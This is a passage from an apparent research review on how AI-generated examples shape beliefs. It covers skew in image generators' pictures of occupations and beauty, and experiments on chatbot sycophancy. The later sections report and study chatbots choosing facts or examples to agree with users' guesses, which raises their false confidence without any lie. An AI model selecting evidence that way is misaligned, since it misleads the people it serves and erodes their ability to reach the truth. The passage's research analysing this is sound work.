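For this reason, a change in belief after an example doesn't by itself show that the reader made the teacher assumption. Suppose a woman's estimate of how many fishermen have beards rises from 50% to 80% after a chatbot gives her six bearded examples. The random-draw assumption would justify exactly that rise, as calculated earlier, but she might also have reached 80% because bearded men came to mind first. Even a rise to 94%, the figure for a teacher who matches the true share, would be weak evidence of a teacher assumption, because ease of recall doesn't predict any particular number and so could also produce 94%.

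Telling people that the source is a model only partly helps to distinguish the three explanations. If a label reduces the effect, readers were probably making some assumption about who chose the example. If it doesn't, as could happen in experiments that label pictures as AI-generated, all three explanations remain possible. Readers may be unable to stop thinking of the picture, they may not know how to correct for a machine's choices, or they may think a machine that has read so much about fishermen must know what a typical one looks like.

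## Pictures of people and viewers' estimates of percentages

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion turn a written request into a picture. Their pictures of people can be skewed and homogeneous in the same ways as written examples. The pictures also suit experiments, because a participant can look at six in a few minutes and then estimate a percentage.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran the closest test so far of whether a model's examples change what people think is common. They first asked Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 image generator, for 10,000 pictures of people in each of 32 occupations and trained a program to classify the faces by apparent race and gender. Men made up 91% of the accountants and 99.8% of the chefs, while women made up 99% of the nurses. White people made up 88% of the dietitians,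 and Black people 88% of the security guards.

When the request was for "a photo of a person", 65% of the pictures showed men, although men and women were equally common in a sample of 88,714 faces from the model's training data. White people made up 63% of that sample but only 47% of the pictures. Sharpening can't explain either difference, because it would have kept the even split between men and women and enlarged the White majority. The comparison is rough because the sample included faces from any picture with a keyword such as "face" or "child", and the model may have learned something different about "a person".

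The pictures were also homogeneous. AlDahoul and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of SDXL's faces and found that Middle Eastern faces resembled one another most and White faces least. In a small sample that they inspected by eye, every Middle Eastern man had a beard.

### Six pictures and one question

The researchers then ran four preregistered studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data. The participants were US residents who spoke English as their first language. Each saw six pictures, described the person in each one, and estimated a percentage. Some saw a uniform set from SDXL, while others saw a varied set from versions of SDXL that the researchers had altered to draw a wider range of people.

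| Who the pictures showed | Uniform set | Varied set | What participants estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups | Share of White people in that US occupation |
| Accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Three men and three women | Share of men in that US occupation |
| Middle Eastern men | Six men with beards | Men with varying amounts of facial hair | Share of Middle Eastern men with beards |
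| Middle Eastern women | Six women with head coverings | Three with head coverings and three without | Share of Middle Eastern women who wear them |

For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. People who saw the uniform set gave higher estimates than this group in every study except the one about race, where the difference wasn't significant. Those who saw the varied set gave lower estimates than this group in all four studies. The researchers also told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had, but this made no significant difference.

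AlDahoul and colleagues show the answers as box plots and don't give the averages in the text, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

Bayes' rule offers one explanation for why six White chefs had no significant effect on viewers' estimates of race but a mixed set did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a viewer thinks 70% of chefs are White, as firmly as if she had met ten chefs, seven of them White, and that she treats the pictured chefs as random draws. After seeing six White chefs, her estimate rises to 13 out of 16, or 81%. After seeing the varied set, with one White chef in six, it falls to 8 out of 16, or 50%. The uniform set moves her estimate by only 11 points, compared with 20 for the varied set, because six White chefs are closer to what she expected.

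The researchers put the uniform sets together for the experiment. The next table gives how often an ordinary user would get one, calculated from SDXL's own proportions and assuming that each picture is independent of the others.

| Occupation | Feature | Share of SDXL's pictures | Chance that six in a row have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | White | 61% | 5% |
| Journalist | White | 80% | 26% |
| Dietitian | White | 88% | 45% |
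| Accountant | Man | 91% | 56% |
| Mathematician | Man | 96% | 77% |
| Tailor | Man | 99% | 97% |

The gender study comes closer than the race study to what SDXL users would see. SDXL would almost always produce six men if asked for six tailors, but would rarely produce six White people if asked for six chefs. The race study's single-race sets also contained three men and three women, although SDXL almost never draws a woman as a chef.

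### Lower estimates and accurate estimates

AlDahoul and colleagues write that the uniform pictures increased bias and the varied ones reduced it. They base this on whether estimates went up or down, without comparing the answers with official figures. But a lower estimate is more accurate only if the earlier one was too high.

The problem is clearest in the race study. One person in six (17%) in the varied set was White, but the share of American chefs, dietitians and journalists who are White is far larger. Suppose 75% of chefs were White. The viewer who started at 70% would end up 6 points too high after seeing the uniform set and 25 points too low after seeing the varied one. The varied set itself would also be further from the true share, at 58 points away compared with 25 for the uniform set.

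Official figures for race are hard to match to the question. The picture set has separate categories for Latino, Middle Eastern and White people, whereas US labour statistics have traditionally counted many Latinos and most people of Middle Eastern descent as White. A participant who used the picture set's categories could therefore give a sensible estimate of the percentage of White people that was well below the official figure.

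The claim about bias is more plausible for gender. Women are a majority of accountants and auditors in the US government's labour statistics, so a set of three men and three women is closer to the real proportion than a set of six men. It would also correct a viewer who thought most accountants were men. Tailors are harder to check, because the official category also includes dressmakers and sewers, most of whom are women. A participant who pictured someone fitting a suit may have had a different job in mind.

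There is no obvious figure to compare with the estimates for beards and head coverings, because customs vary widely across the Middle East and the questions didn't say which countries to include.

The beard and head-covering studies provide some evidence about how varied people think a group is. If a viewer's estimate of how many Middle Eastern men have beards rises from 60% to 80%, the implied chance that two randomly chosen men differ on this falls from 48% to 32%. But nobody asked participants whether Middle Eastern men were alike in other ways, such as their dress or opinions, so the studies can't show whether seeing a row of bearded faces makes people think the men are more alike in general.

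### Picking out a financial manager

Another experiment measured choices instead of percentages. For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for colour headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race, so the images over-represented White men by more than 40 percentage points.

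Participants first completed 100 rounds of a choice task. In each round they saw photographs of six real people (a White, an Asian and a Black man, and a woman of each of these races) and clicked on the one most likely to be a financial manager. The researchers had matched the photographs for age and attractiveness. Participants then looked at images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, knowing that AI had made them. They then did another 100 rounds of the choice task.

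Participants chose the White man in 32.4% of rounds before seeing the pictures of managers and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that looked at fractals, which are abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The change was about 7 percentage points larger in the group that saw the managers (95% confidence interval 1 to 13 points). A slightly modified follow-up experiment gave the same result.

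These figures show how often participants chose the White man, not what percentage of financial managers they thought were White men. Someone who thought that White men made up 30% of financial managers, and that no other group exceeded 25%, should choose the White man every time because he would always be the best guess. He may not actually be the best guess, since the official figure implies that White women outnumber White men among American financial managers if the racial mix is the same for both sexes. Yet participants chose the White woman only 15% of the time before seeing the pictures and 14% afterwards.

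Participants may have clicked on the face that best fitted their idea of a financial manager. The pictures could have changed that idea, which is a kind of prototype, without changing anyone's estimate of a percentage.

### Why an AI label matters in one task and not in another

A different experiment by Glickman and Sharot found that telling participants the source was AI made it more influential. Participants saw sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier. The researchers trained a program on answers from earlier participants, who had answered "more sad" 53% of the time, slightly too often. The program exaggerated this tendency, labeling sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

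In each of 300 rounds, new participants judged a set of faces, saw an answer from the program or from another person, and could then change their own answer. The researchers swapped the labels for some groups, so that participants thought the program's answers came from a person, or a person's answers came from a program. Each group had 50 participants.

| Real source of the answers | What the researchers said it was | How often participants switched after a disagreement | Rise in participants' own "more sad" answers |
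|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

The last column covers the answers participants gave before they saw the other answer in that round, so they couldn't have been copying it. The AI label roughly doubled switching for the program's answers and almost tripled it for people's answers. Its effect on participants' own first answers was weaker and grew over the rounds, but the average difference across all rounds was not statistically significant.

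One possible reason the label mattered here and not in the picture studies is that the source in the face task answered the same question as the participant, so its skill was relevant. Someone who thinks a program is better at judging 12 faces in half a second has good reason to follow it. A picture of an accountant doesn't directly answer how many accountants are men, and a viewer who learns that AI drew it learns little about why the accountant is a man.

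The studies also compared AI with different sources. In the face task, the other source was a fellow participant, who had no obvious advantage. In the picture studies, it was an artist, who also invents people, so neither label would have led viewers to think the six accountants had been picked at random from the profession. To test whether the selection assumption matters, researchers could show everyone the same six pictures and tell one group that AI had invented the people and another that the pictures were portraits of accountants picked at random from a professional register. If the second group's estimates moved more, viewers must have taken some account of how the examples were picked.

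The amount of exposure may also have mattered. The label's effect on people's own judgements in the face task built up over 300 rounds, but participants in the picture studies saw only six pictures.

The picture studies could also have missed a small effect. AlDahoul and colleagues calculated that they needed 135 participants to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Even with 135 people in each group, a comparison of two labels would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation. If estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be about 7 points, and the comparison would usually miss a label's effect if it lowered estimates by only 4 points. The researchers conclude that the effect is "entirely driven by the image's content", but a non-significant difference can't support a claim that strong.

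Some viewers may also have trusted the pictures less because AI made them while others trusted them more, which would leave the average unchanged.

*Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* describes five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults that measured which content people chose. Awareness of stereotypes alone didn't stop people from choosing ones that seemed harmless, but cutting the amount of stereotyped content on offer reduced biased choices. This again suggests that changing the pictures has more effect than warning people about them, although choosing a picture for a poster is different from believing that it is typical.

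### Image searches and invented résumés

Before image generators became popular, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) studied the same question with search engines in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They found that women made up 11% of the people in image results for "CEO", compared with 27% of American chief executives. They also asked participants to estimate the share of women in various occupations, later showed them search results with an altered mix of men and women, and had them estimate again. The results accounted for about 7% of the second estimates. If this is a simple weighting, someone who first said 30% and then saw results that were 80% women would answer 33.5%.

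That is a small shift. In the chef example, the viewer gave six pictures a weight of 6/16, or 38%. People already know something about most occupations, so their first estimates may rest on far more than ten remembered cases.

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues found more gender bias in online images than in online text. In their experiment, people who searched Google for images of occupations had more gender-biased beliefs afterward than people who searched for written descriptions. A text can mention a plumber without specifying gender, but a photograph nearly always suggests one. A person who asks a chatbot for a picture may therefore get information about gender that she didn't request and wouldn't have received in a written answer.

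Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied age as well as gender in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published in *Nature*. Women looked younger than men across about 1.4 million online images and videos, particularly in high-status and well-paid occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants who had seen a picture of a woman in an occupation estimated a lower average age for people in that job than participants who hadn't searched for pictures of it. Those who had seen a picture of a man estimated a higher average age.

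The same study had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés for men and women with invented names. The women were younger on average and had less work experience. When ChatGPT then scored résumés, it gave older men the highest scores. As with the patient vignettes, an employer who saw only one of these résumés would have no reason to suspect a skew.

The 459 participants looked at Google images, not the résumés. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT's examples were skewed and that beliefs changed after an image search, but it doesn't show that reading the résumés changes beliefs. People also have different reasons to generalize from the two sources. Most search results have been photographs of real people, including models in stock photographs, and a viewer can scroll through dozens at once, so she might reasonably treat them as a rough sample of pictures on the web. A chatbot usually returns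 one or a few pictures of people who don't exist.

### Skew in newer image models

SDXL is old by 2026 standards, so its figures may not describe the pictures people see today. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 100 pictures per occupation from each model. The table gives the share of men in the pictures and the average gap between the share of women in the pictures and the share in US labour statistics.

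| Model | Men in the pictures | Average shortfall of women |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77% | 27 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77% | 28 points |
| SDXL | 81% | 31 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70% | 20 points |

The skew got slightly worse before it improved. It also didn't always follow popular stereotypes. People commonly associate hair styling with women, who make up 92% of American hair stylists but only 31% of those in SDXL's pictures. A viewer who took these pictures as typical would come to believe that women are a minority of hair stylists, which few people believed before.

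The percentages depend on how researchers ask for the pictures and classify them. In the earlier measurements, 0.5% of the pilots in SDXL's pictures were women. Gupta and Brown found that between 12% and 20% were women in the model generations up to and including SDXL. They used different requests, smaller pictures and another program to identify gender. They checked that program by hand on only 50 pictures.

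Their test of only 20 pictures per occupation suggests that OpenAI's GPT-image-1, a more recent commercial model, is less skewed toward men. Men made up 68.5% of its pictures for five occupations, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models.

Image tools from different companies can differ more than those from different generations. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* examined 400 pictures of American hospital executives from each of three tools. Men made up 86.5% of the executives from DALL-E, 69.5% from Midjourney and 50.3% from Google's Imagen. A viewer shown six random pictures would see only men 42% of the time with DALL-E and less than 2% of the time with Imagen.

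An image generator that draws equal numbers of men and women may still draw unusually attractive people. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, using prompts that didn't mention looks. They had 550 Americans rate the attractiveness of some of the faces from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.1, and all 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

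The gap hasn't clearly narrowed in newer releases. It grew from 0.97 points in Midjourney version 6 to 1.62 in version 8, and shrank only from 2.06 to 1.81 for OpenAI's models. Automated measures suggested a larger improvement, but they agreed only moderately with the human raters, who are the better guide to what viewers see.

### Judging real candidates after artificial ones

Alvero and colleagues then tested whether these faces affect how people judge others. They asked 570 American adults to rate applicants for a customer service job. Each participant saw 12 real test candidates, whose photographs and qualifications were the same for everyone, mixed with eight other profiles. Depending on the group, these eight had ordinary photographs, retouched versions of them, or AI-generated faces.

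Participants who saw the AI faces recommended 72.5% of the test candidates for an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw the ordinary photographs, a difference of about one candidate in 20. They also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower on suitability for hiring and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness. The retouched photographs had no such effect.

In this experiment, judgements moved away from the examples, whereas in the other experiments they moved towards them. Participants may still have taken the AI faces as typical of applicants. If so, they would expect better-looking applicants in general, and the ordinary ones would seem below average. But a face may also look plainer right after a more attractive one, even if the viewer hasn't changed her mind about applicants. Alvero and colleagues say the experiment shows that exposure mattered but not why. Asking participants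 how attractive they thought the average applicant was would have helped to separate these explanations.

The size of the effect may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers chose AI faces with high attractiveness ratings, averaging 5.75. No generator's faces averaged more than about 5.2 in the human ratings, so the participants saw more attractive faces than any of the generators usually produces.

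### Priming, guessing the aim, and time

In each picture experiment, participants gave a judgement soon after seeing the pictures. As with the prison guard and the carjackings, their answers could have changed because the examples came to mind easily, an effect psychologists call priming.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. In the race study, they had to state the apparent race of each of six chefs and then immediately estimate what percentage of chefs are White. The connection would have been easy to see, so some might have given the answer the pictures seemed to suggest and others resisted it.

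People who saw no pictures also didn't answer the questions about each face, so any difference between them and the people who saw pictures could come partly from the latter having just classified six people by race. Comparing the uniform set with the varied set is more reliable, since both groups did the same tasks. That comparison shows that the content of the pictures affected the answers, but not how much each set changed what people would otherwise have said.

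Paying people for accurate answers gives them a reason to say what they really think. Glickman and Sharot paid performance bonuses in the task with the 12 faces and in another in which participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. In the dots task, one program overstated the percentage by about 25 points. Participants gave their own estimates before they saw the program's, but their overestimates still rose from 0.6 points at the start to 2.7 points while they worked with it. An accurate program made participants' estimates more accurate. A biased source can therefore influence people even when they are paid to be accurate. The researchers didn't report a similar bonus for the choices of financial managers, so that result is more open to doubt.

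The dots task also suggests that asking people whether examples influenced them isn't a good test. Participants thought the accurate program had affected them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

Little is known about how long the effects last, and Glickman and Sharot leave the question to future research. The 2024 image-search study retested participants' automatic associations between gender and different fields three days later, and those who had searched for images still showed more bias than the control group. But an automatic association between men and science can persist without affecting an estimate of how many scientists are men.

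Researchers could help with all of these problems in the six-picture studies by contacting participants again a week later. They could include the question about beards in a longer survey about something else, with a small payment for accurate answers where official figures exist. Participants would remember the faces less clearly and find the purpose of the question harder to guess. If their estimates were still higher than those of people who had seen no pictures, that would be good evidence of a changed belief. If the estimates had fallen to the same level, pictures could still affect the estimates of people who see new ones every day, so a further study would need to show participants pictures repeatedly over several weeks.

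## A number game in which the chatbot chooses the examples

In the picture experiments, everyone in a group saw the same six faces. A chatbot can also fit its examples to what a user has said. If a user says that fishermen are mostly old men and then asks for a few examples, the chatbot may describe more old men than it otherwise would. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users *sycophancy*. Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a well-known number puzzle to study what happens when sycophancy affects the choice of examples.

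The puzzle comes from the psychologist Peter Wason's *Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). He told people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sequences. An experimenter said yes or no to each one. A typical mistake is to guess "even numbers going up by two", try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear yes both times and announce that guess as the rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

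According to the summary in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of the 29 participants were right on their first announcement, though 21 eventually found the rule. Those six had proposed, on average, about 1.8 sequences that broke their own guess for every one that fitted it. Among people whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was about 0.2. Testing a sequence that fits the guess can be useful if the true rule is narrower than the guess, because the answer may be "no". But Wason's rule was much broader than most people's guesses, so the sequences that fitted their guesses fitted the rule too.

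### Five ways to choose the examples

Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "even numbers" and had a chatbot supply examples. Their 557 participants played three rounds and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot worked differently in each of five conditions.

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
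| Followed instructions to give evidence against the guess | 14.1% |
| Followed instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| Followed instructions to give evidence for the guess | 8.4% |
| Default GPT-5.1, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Of the people who saw random examples, 30% found the rule, five times the share among people who used the default chatbot. People's confidence in their guesses fell by an average of 56.8 points with random examples and 20.6 points in the disconfirming condition, but rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and 9.5 points in the confirming condition.

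Random examples usually refute a wrong guess. Suppose the three-number sequences use only the even numbers from 2 to 100, which gives 125,000 possibilities. A random sequence fits "even numbers going up by two" about once in 2,600 times, and "even numbers in increasing order" 16% of the time. The sequence 88-14-52 rules out both. A counterexample chosen to refute one guess may rule out fewer wrong guesses. For instance, 4-8-12 refutes "going up by two" but is consistent with "going up in equal steps". This may be why the disconfirming chatbot helped less than random examples did.

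### More confidence and no progress

Batista and Griffiths explain the rise in confidence with a proof about a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly but is mistaken about how the chatbot picks its examples. The chatbot draws a sequence at random from those that fit her guess, but she believes it was drawn at random from those that fit the true rule.

Suppose she thinks two rules are equally likely. The narrow one covers 10 sequences, and the wide one covers 1,000, including those 10. She guesses the narrow rule, so the chatbot shows her one of its 10 sequences. She reasons that this sequence had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing if the narrow rule is true and a 1 in 1,000 chance if the wide one is. By the size principle, the odds are now 100 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule, and her belief in it rises from 50% to 99%. But the chatbot would have shown her one of those 10 sequences whichever rule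 was true, so she has learned nothing about the rule.

Another user starts from the same 50/50 belief and guesses the wide rule. The chatbot draws a sequence from all 1,000, and 99% of the time it doesn't fit the narrow rule, so she rules that rule out. The other 1% of the time, she becomes 99% sure of the narrow rule. On average, she ends up about 1% sure of the narrow rule.

On average, users are therefore about 99% sure of their own guesses. With equal numbers of both kinds of user, the average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%. If the wide rule were true and the chatbot had instead drawn its examples from it, that average would have fallen to 1%.

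The general version is short. Write *h\** for the user's guess and *d* for the example. Averaged over all guesses and all examples, the new belief in any rule *h* is

Σ P(h\*) P(d | h\*) P(h | d) = Σ P(d) P(h | d) = P(h).

The first sum runs over guesses and examples. Summing over all the guesses that could have produced a given example gives P(d), the probability the user assigned to that example beforehand. Averaging her new beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, gives her old belief. The true rule doesn't appear in the calculation, so more examples don't bring the average any closer to it.

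Meanwhile, each user's belief in her own guess is multiplied, on average, by Σ P(d | h\*)² / P(d). This factor is never less than 1, and it equals 1 only if her guess gives each example the same probability she already gave it. For the user with the narrow guess it is 1.98, so her belief rises from 50% to an average of 99%.

The average belief stays the same only if users guess each rule as often as its prior probability implies. If every user in the example guessed the narrow rule, the average belief in it would rise to 99%. That could easily happen with this puzzle, because almost everybody thinks of the same few narrow rules when they see 2-4-6.

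### Two users and two kinds of fishermen

The repeated lighthouse keepers and male heart patients described earlier came from requests that didn't reveal what the user believed. When a chatbot chooses examples to fit the user's guess, the skew varies from user to user.

Suppose half of all fishermen are over fifty, but half the users think most are older than that and the other half think most are younger. If the chatbot always chooses examples that match the user's belief, half the users see only older fishermen and half see only younger ones. A researcher who pooled all the answers would find that 50% of the fishermen were over fifty, which matches the base rate. The researcher might conclude that the examples were varied and had no skew, even though every user saw a skew of 50 percentage points.

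To detect this, researchers need to state different beliefs in otherwise identical requests. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did this to study which arguments a chatbot raises. For each of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, they wrote two opening messages in which the user leaned in opposite directions. In its first reply, a chatbot set up to resemble ordinary consumer products was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if that consideration supported the user's leaning. Replies from 54 other models were about as one-sided on average.

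Nobody has established why chatbots do this. Batista and Griffiths suggest, among other things, that a model may treat a request for help as a request to check the user's guess, or may have learned in post-training that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven models play Wason's game as the guesser, so there was no user to please. GPT-4o proposed four sequences that fitted its guess for every one that broke it, and most of the other models also proposed more sequences that fitted their guesses than sequences that broke them. Some of what looks like flattery may therefore be a habit in how models test ideas, which they could have picked up from human writing.

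### Doubts about the interpretation

Batista and Griffiths say that sycophancy does harm by leaving out data that would conflict with a user's guess. If that fully explained the harm, a chatbot that deliberately supplied conflicting data should have helped a lot. But the disconfirming and confirming conditions did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule. The gap was 5.7 percentage points, and with about 110 people in each condition, the margin of error is around 8 points. The experiment clearly shows that random examples help, but it doesn't settle whether examples chosen to contradict a user's guess also help.

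The claim that the default chatbot performed like one told to confirm the guess also rests on a lenient test. Batista and Griffiths counted the two discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points. The rates were 5.9% and 8.4%, and even the disconfirming condition's rate was within 11.9 points of the default chatbot's. The evidence on confidence is better, because confidence rose in the default and confirming conditions and fell sharply in the disconfirming one.

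The share of participants who dropped out also varied by condition, which can distort a comparison if struggling participants were more likely to leave. This probably can't explain the main result. Even if a fifth of the people who saw random examples had left, and none of them would have found the rule, the true rate would be 23.6% instead of 29.5%, still four times the rate for the default chatbot.

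A bigger problem for applying the results to everyday life is that every group used a chatbot. The default chatbot "suppressed discovery" compared with random examples of the true rule, which people rarely have outside a laboratory. The critic Gary Marcus, in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, took the study to show that anyone who uses a chatbot is at risk, and advised: "Want to find truth? Go elsewhere." The experiment can't support that advice, because it didn't test how people do without a chatbot. Wason's participants, who chose their own sequences, did better than the default chatbot's users, but they were looking for a different rule and had up to 45 minutes.

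The task is also abstract, and little depended on the answer. People have firmer beliefs about fishermen or politics than about a sequence of numbers, so agreeable examples might influence them less. But Batista and Griffiths point out that the effect could be stronger on political or social questions, where developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence.

### When agreeable advice moderates choices

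No one seems to have directly replicated the study yet. The closest to a reply is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which cites it and did include a condition without a chatbot. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten of the 30 decisions. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or went straight to their final choice.

On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to it than if they hadn't. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the chatbot made smaller errors. They also became more certain that they had chosen well.

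Participants also estimated how many of the others had chosen above a certain value, with a small payment for accuracy. These estimates measure beliefs about how common a choice is. The chatbot also brought the estimates of people with opposite leanings 0.11 standard deviations closer together.

These results fit with the number game better than they might appear to. If 62% of the chatbot's considerations supported the user's leaning, 38% opposed it, and some of those were probably new to her, whereas in the number game a sequence drawn from her guess never opposes it. She can also judge an argument on its merits without knowing why the chatbot raised it, but she can't learn much from 8-10-12 without knowing how the chatbot picked it. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, supporting considerations rose to 77% and the moderating effect almost disappeared. So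 one-sided selection pushed people towards their first opinion, but with the ordinary chatbot, the useful content outweighed that push.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics, in which short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the third experiment tried to separate the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. The facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. They also note that the standard models in the political experiments had no effect on attitudes, unlike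 the default chatbot in the number game.

People in the political experiments saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who doesn't notice that a chatbot is selecting facts to suit her has no reason to correct for the selection.

### A user who knows that the chatbot selects

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies whether knowing this would be enough, using simulated users who reason perfectly. The user wonders, for instance, whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she says what she thinks, and the chatbot looks at two facts and tells her one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.

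A sycophantic chatbot that never lies can still mislead a user. If vaccines are safe and she says they are dangerous, at least one of the two facts the chatbot can choose from will support her view 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and the chatbot will show her that one. An impartial chatbot, which picks one of the two at random, would show her a supporting fact only 40% of the time. If she thinks the chatbot is impartial, she treats each supporting fact as 1.5 to 1 evidence for her view. As she becomes more convinced, she says more often that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot gives her more supporting facts.

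If she knew that the chatbot always picked a supporting fact when it had one, she would count a supporting fact as only 1.3 to 1 evidence. An opposing fact would be worth more than usual, 2.25 to 1, because it would mean that neither fact supported her side.

In the simulations, informed users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but had to work out how often. They became 99% sure of something false much less often than naive users but, over a wide range of settings, still more often than with an impartial chatbot. They did worse with a chatbot that told only the truth than with one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot only selects which truths to tell.

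Users can become certain of a falsehood without assuming that the chatbot draws its examples at random, but large errors probably do require some mistake about how it selects them. Bayes' rule limits how often a well-informed user can go wrong. If she starts at even odds and describes the chatbot's possible behaviour correctly, she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates still matter when a product has a billion users. The users in their model were also ideal reasoners, and real people might not make the same corrections.

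### Random draws or a teacher's choice

Batista and Griffiths's proof assumes that users treat the examples as random draws, but their experiment doesn't show that participants did. The fall in confidence after random examples isn't evidence either way, because 88-14-52 refutes "going up by two" however it was chosen. Only the increases in confidence could reveal an assumption about how the examples were selected, and they were small. The user in the proof went from 50% to 99% after one example, while the default chatbot's users gained 5.4 points over three rounds. Those users couldn't have risen very far, since they must have started out fairly confident for the group that saw random examples to have had room to fall by 57 points. Some increase would be reasonable even under weak sampling, because 8-10-12 also eliminates rival guesses such as "numbers below ten".

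The teacher assumption also predicts an increase. A helpful teacher who knew that a student's guess was wrong would show her an example that contradicted it, as in the earlier case of the student who multiplied fractions by the rule for adding them. GPT-4 tended to give such examples early when Ross and Andreas told it what a student wrongly believed. A participant who expected this help from the chatbot would take 8-10-12 as a sign that her guess was right, since a teacher would have shown her a counterexample if it were wrong.

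An experiment to distinguish these assumptions would have to show everyone the same sequence and vary what they are told about its source. Ouyang and Frank describe a precedent in which learners given a teacher's well-chosen points did worse when told that the points were random. The rules should also be closer in size than in the earlier example, where a single random draw already makes the user 99% sure, so a teacher could add almost nothing.

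Suppose the narrow rule covers 40 sequences and the wide rule covers 60, including those 40. Participants think the two rules are equally likely, guess the narrow one, and then see a sequence that fits it. The table shows what they should then believe.

| What participants hear about the source | Belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|
| It picked a sequence to fit their guess | 50% |
| It drew at random from sequences that fit the true rule | 60% |
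| It knows the rule and chose a helpful example without seeing their guess | 75% |
| It knows the rule, saw their guess and chose an example to correct any mistake | 100% |

The 75% comes from applying Shafto and colleagues' formula for teachers repeatedly until the probabilities stop changing. A teacher of the wide rule would favour the 20 sequences that only the wide rule covers, so a sequence from the other 40 is stronger evidence for the narrow rule than it would be if it were drawn at random. In the last row, the teacher would certainly have shown one of those 20 if the guess had been wrong.

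Researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by actually using all four procedures and comparing only the rounds in which the sequence happened to fit both rules. They would tell one more group only that a chatbot had supplied the sequence, and tell another group that the chatbot had also read their guess first. This detail shouldn't affect people who treat the chatbot's examples as random draws. It should make people more confident if they think of the chatbot as a teacher, and less confident if they suspect it of telling them what they want to hear.

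## Whether people read a machine's examples as a teacher's

Experiments with human teachers show that people draw different conclusions from the same examples depending on whether they think a teacher picked them. Researchers know much less about what people assume when the examples come from a machine.

### Lines and rectangles

The clearest evidence comes from the second half of the experiment in which students picked three lines to teach somebody about the lengths in a pack. Shafto and colleagues showed three lines to each of 84 new participants. Some saw lines that a student had picked for teaching, and others saw random ones. In both groups, the researchers told some participants that a person had picked the lines to teach, and others that the lines were a random sample. Participants then rated how likely each of nine more lines, from 1 to 28 mm long, was to belong to the same category.

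Participants who heard about a teacher accepted a narrower range of lengths. If the groups were equally large, the published test statistic implies a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Being stricter made sense because a teacher who can show three lines will probably include a short one and a long one, so lines well outside that range probably don't belong. Three random lines often miss both ends of the full range, so someone who thinks they are random should allow for shorter and longer ones.

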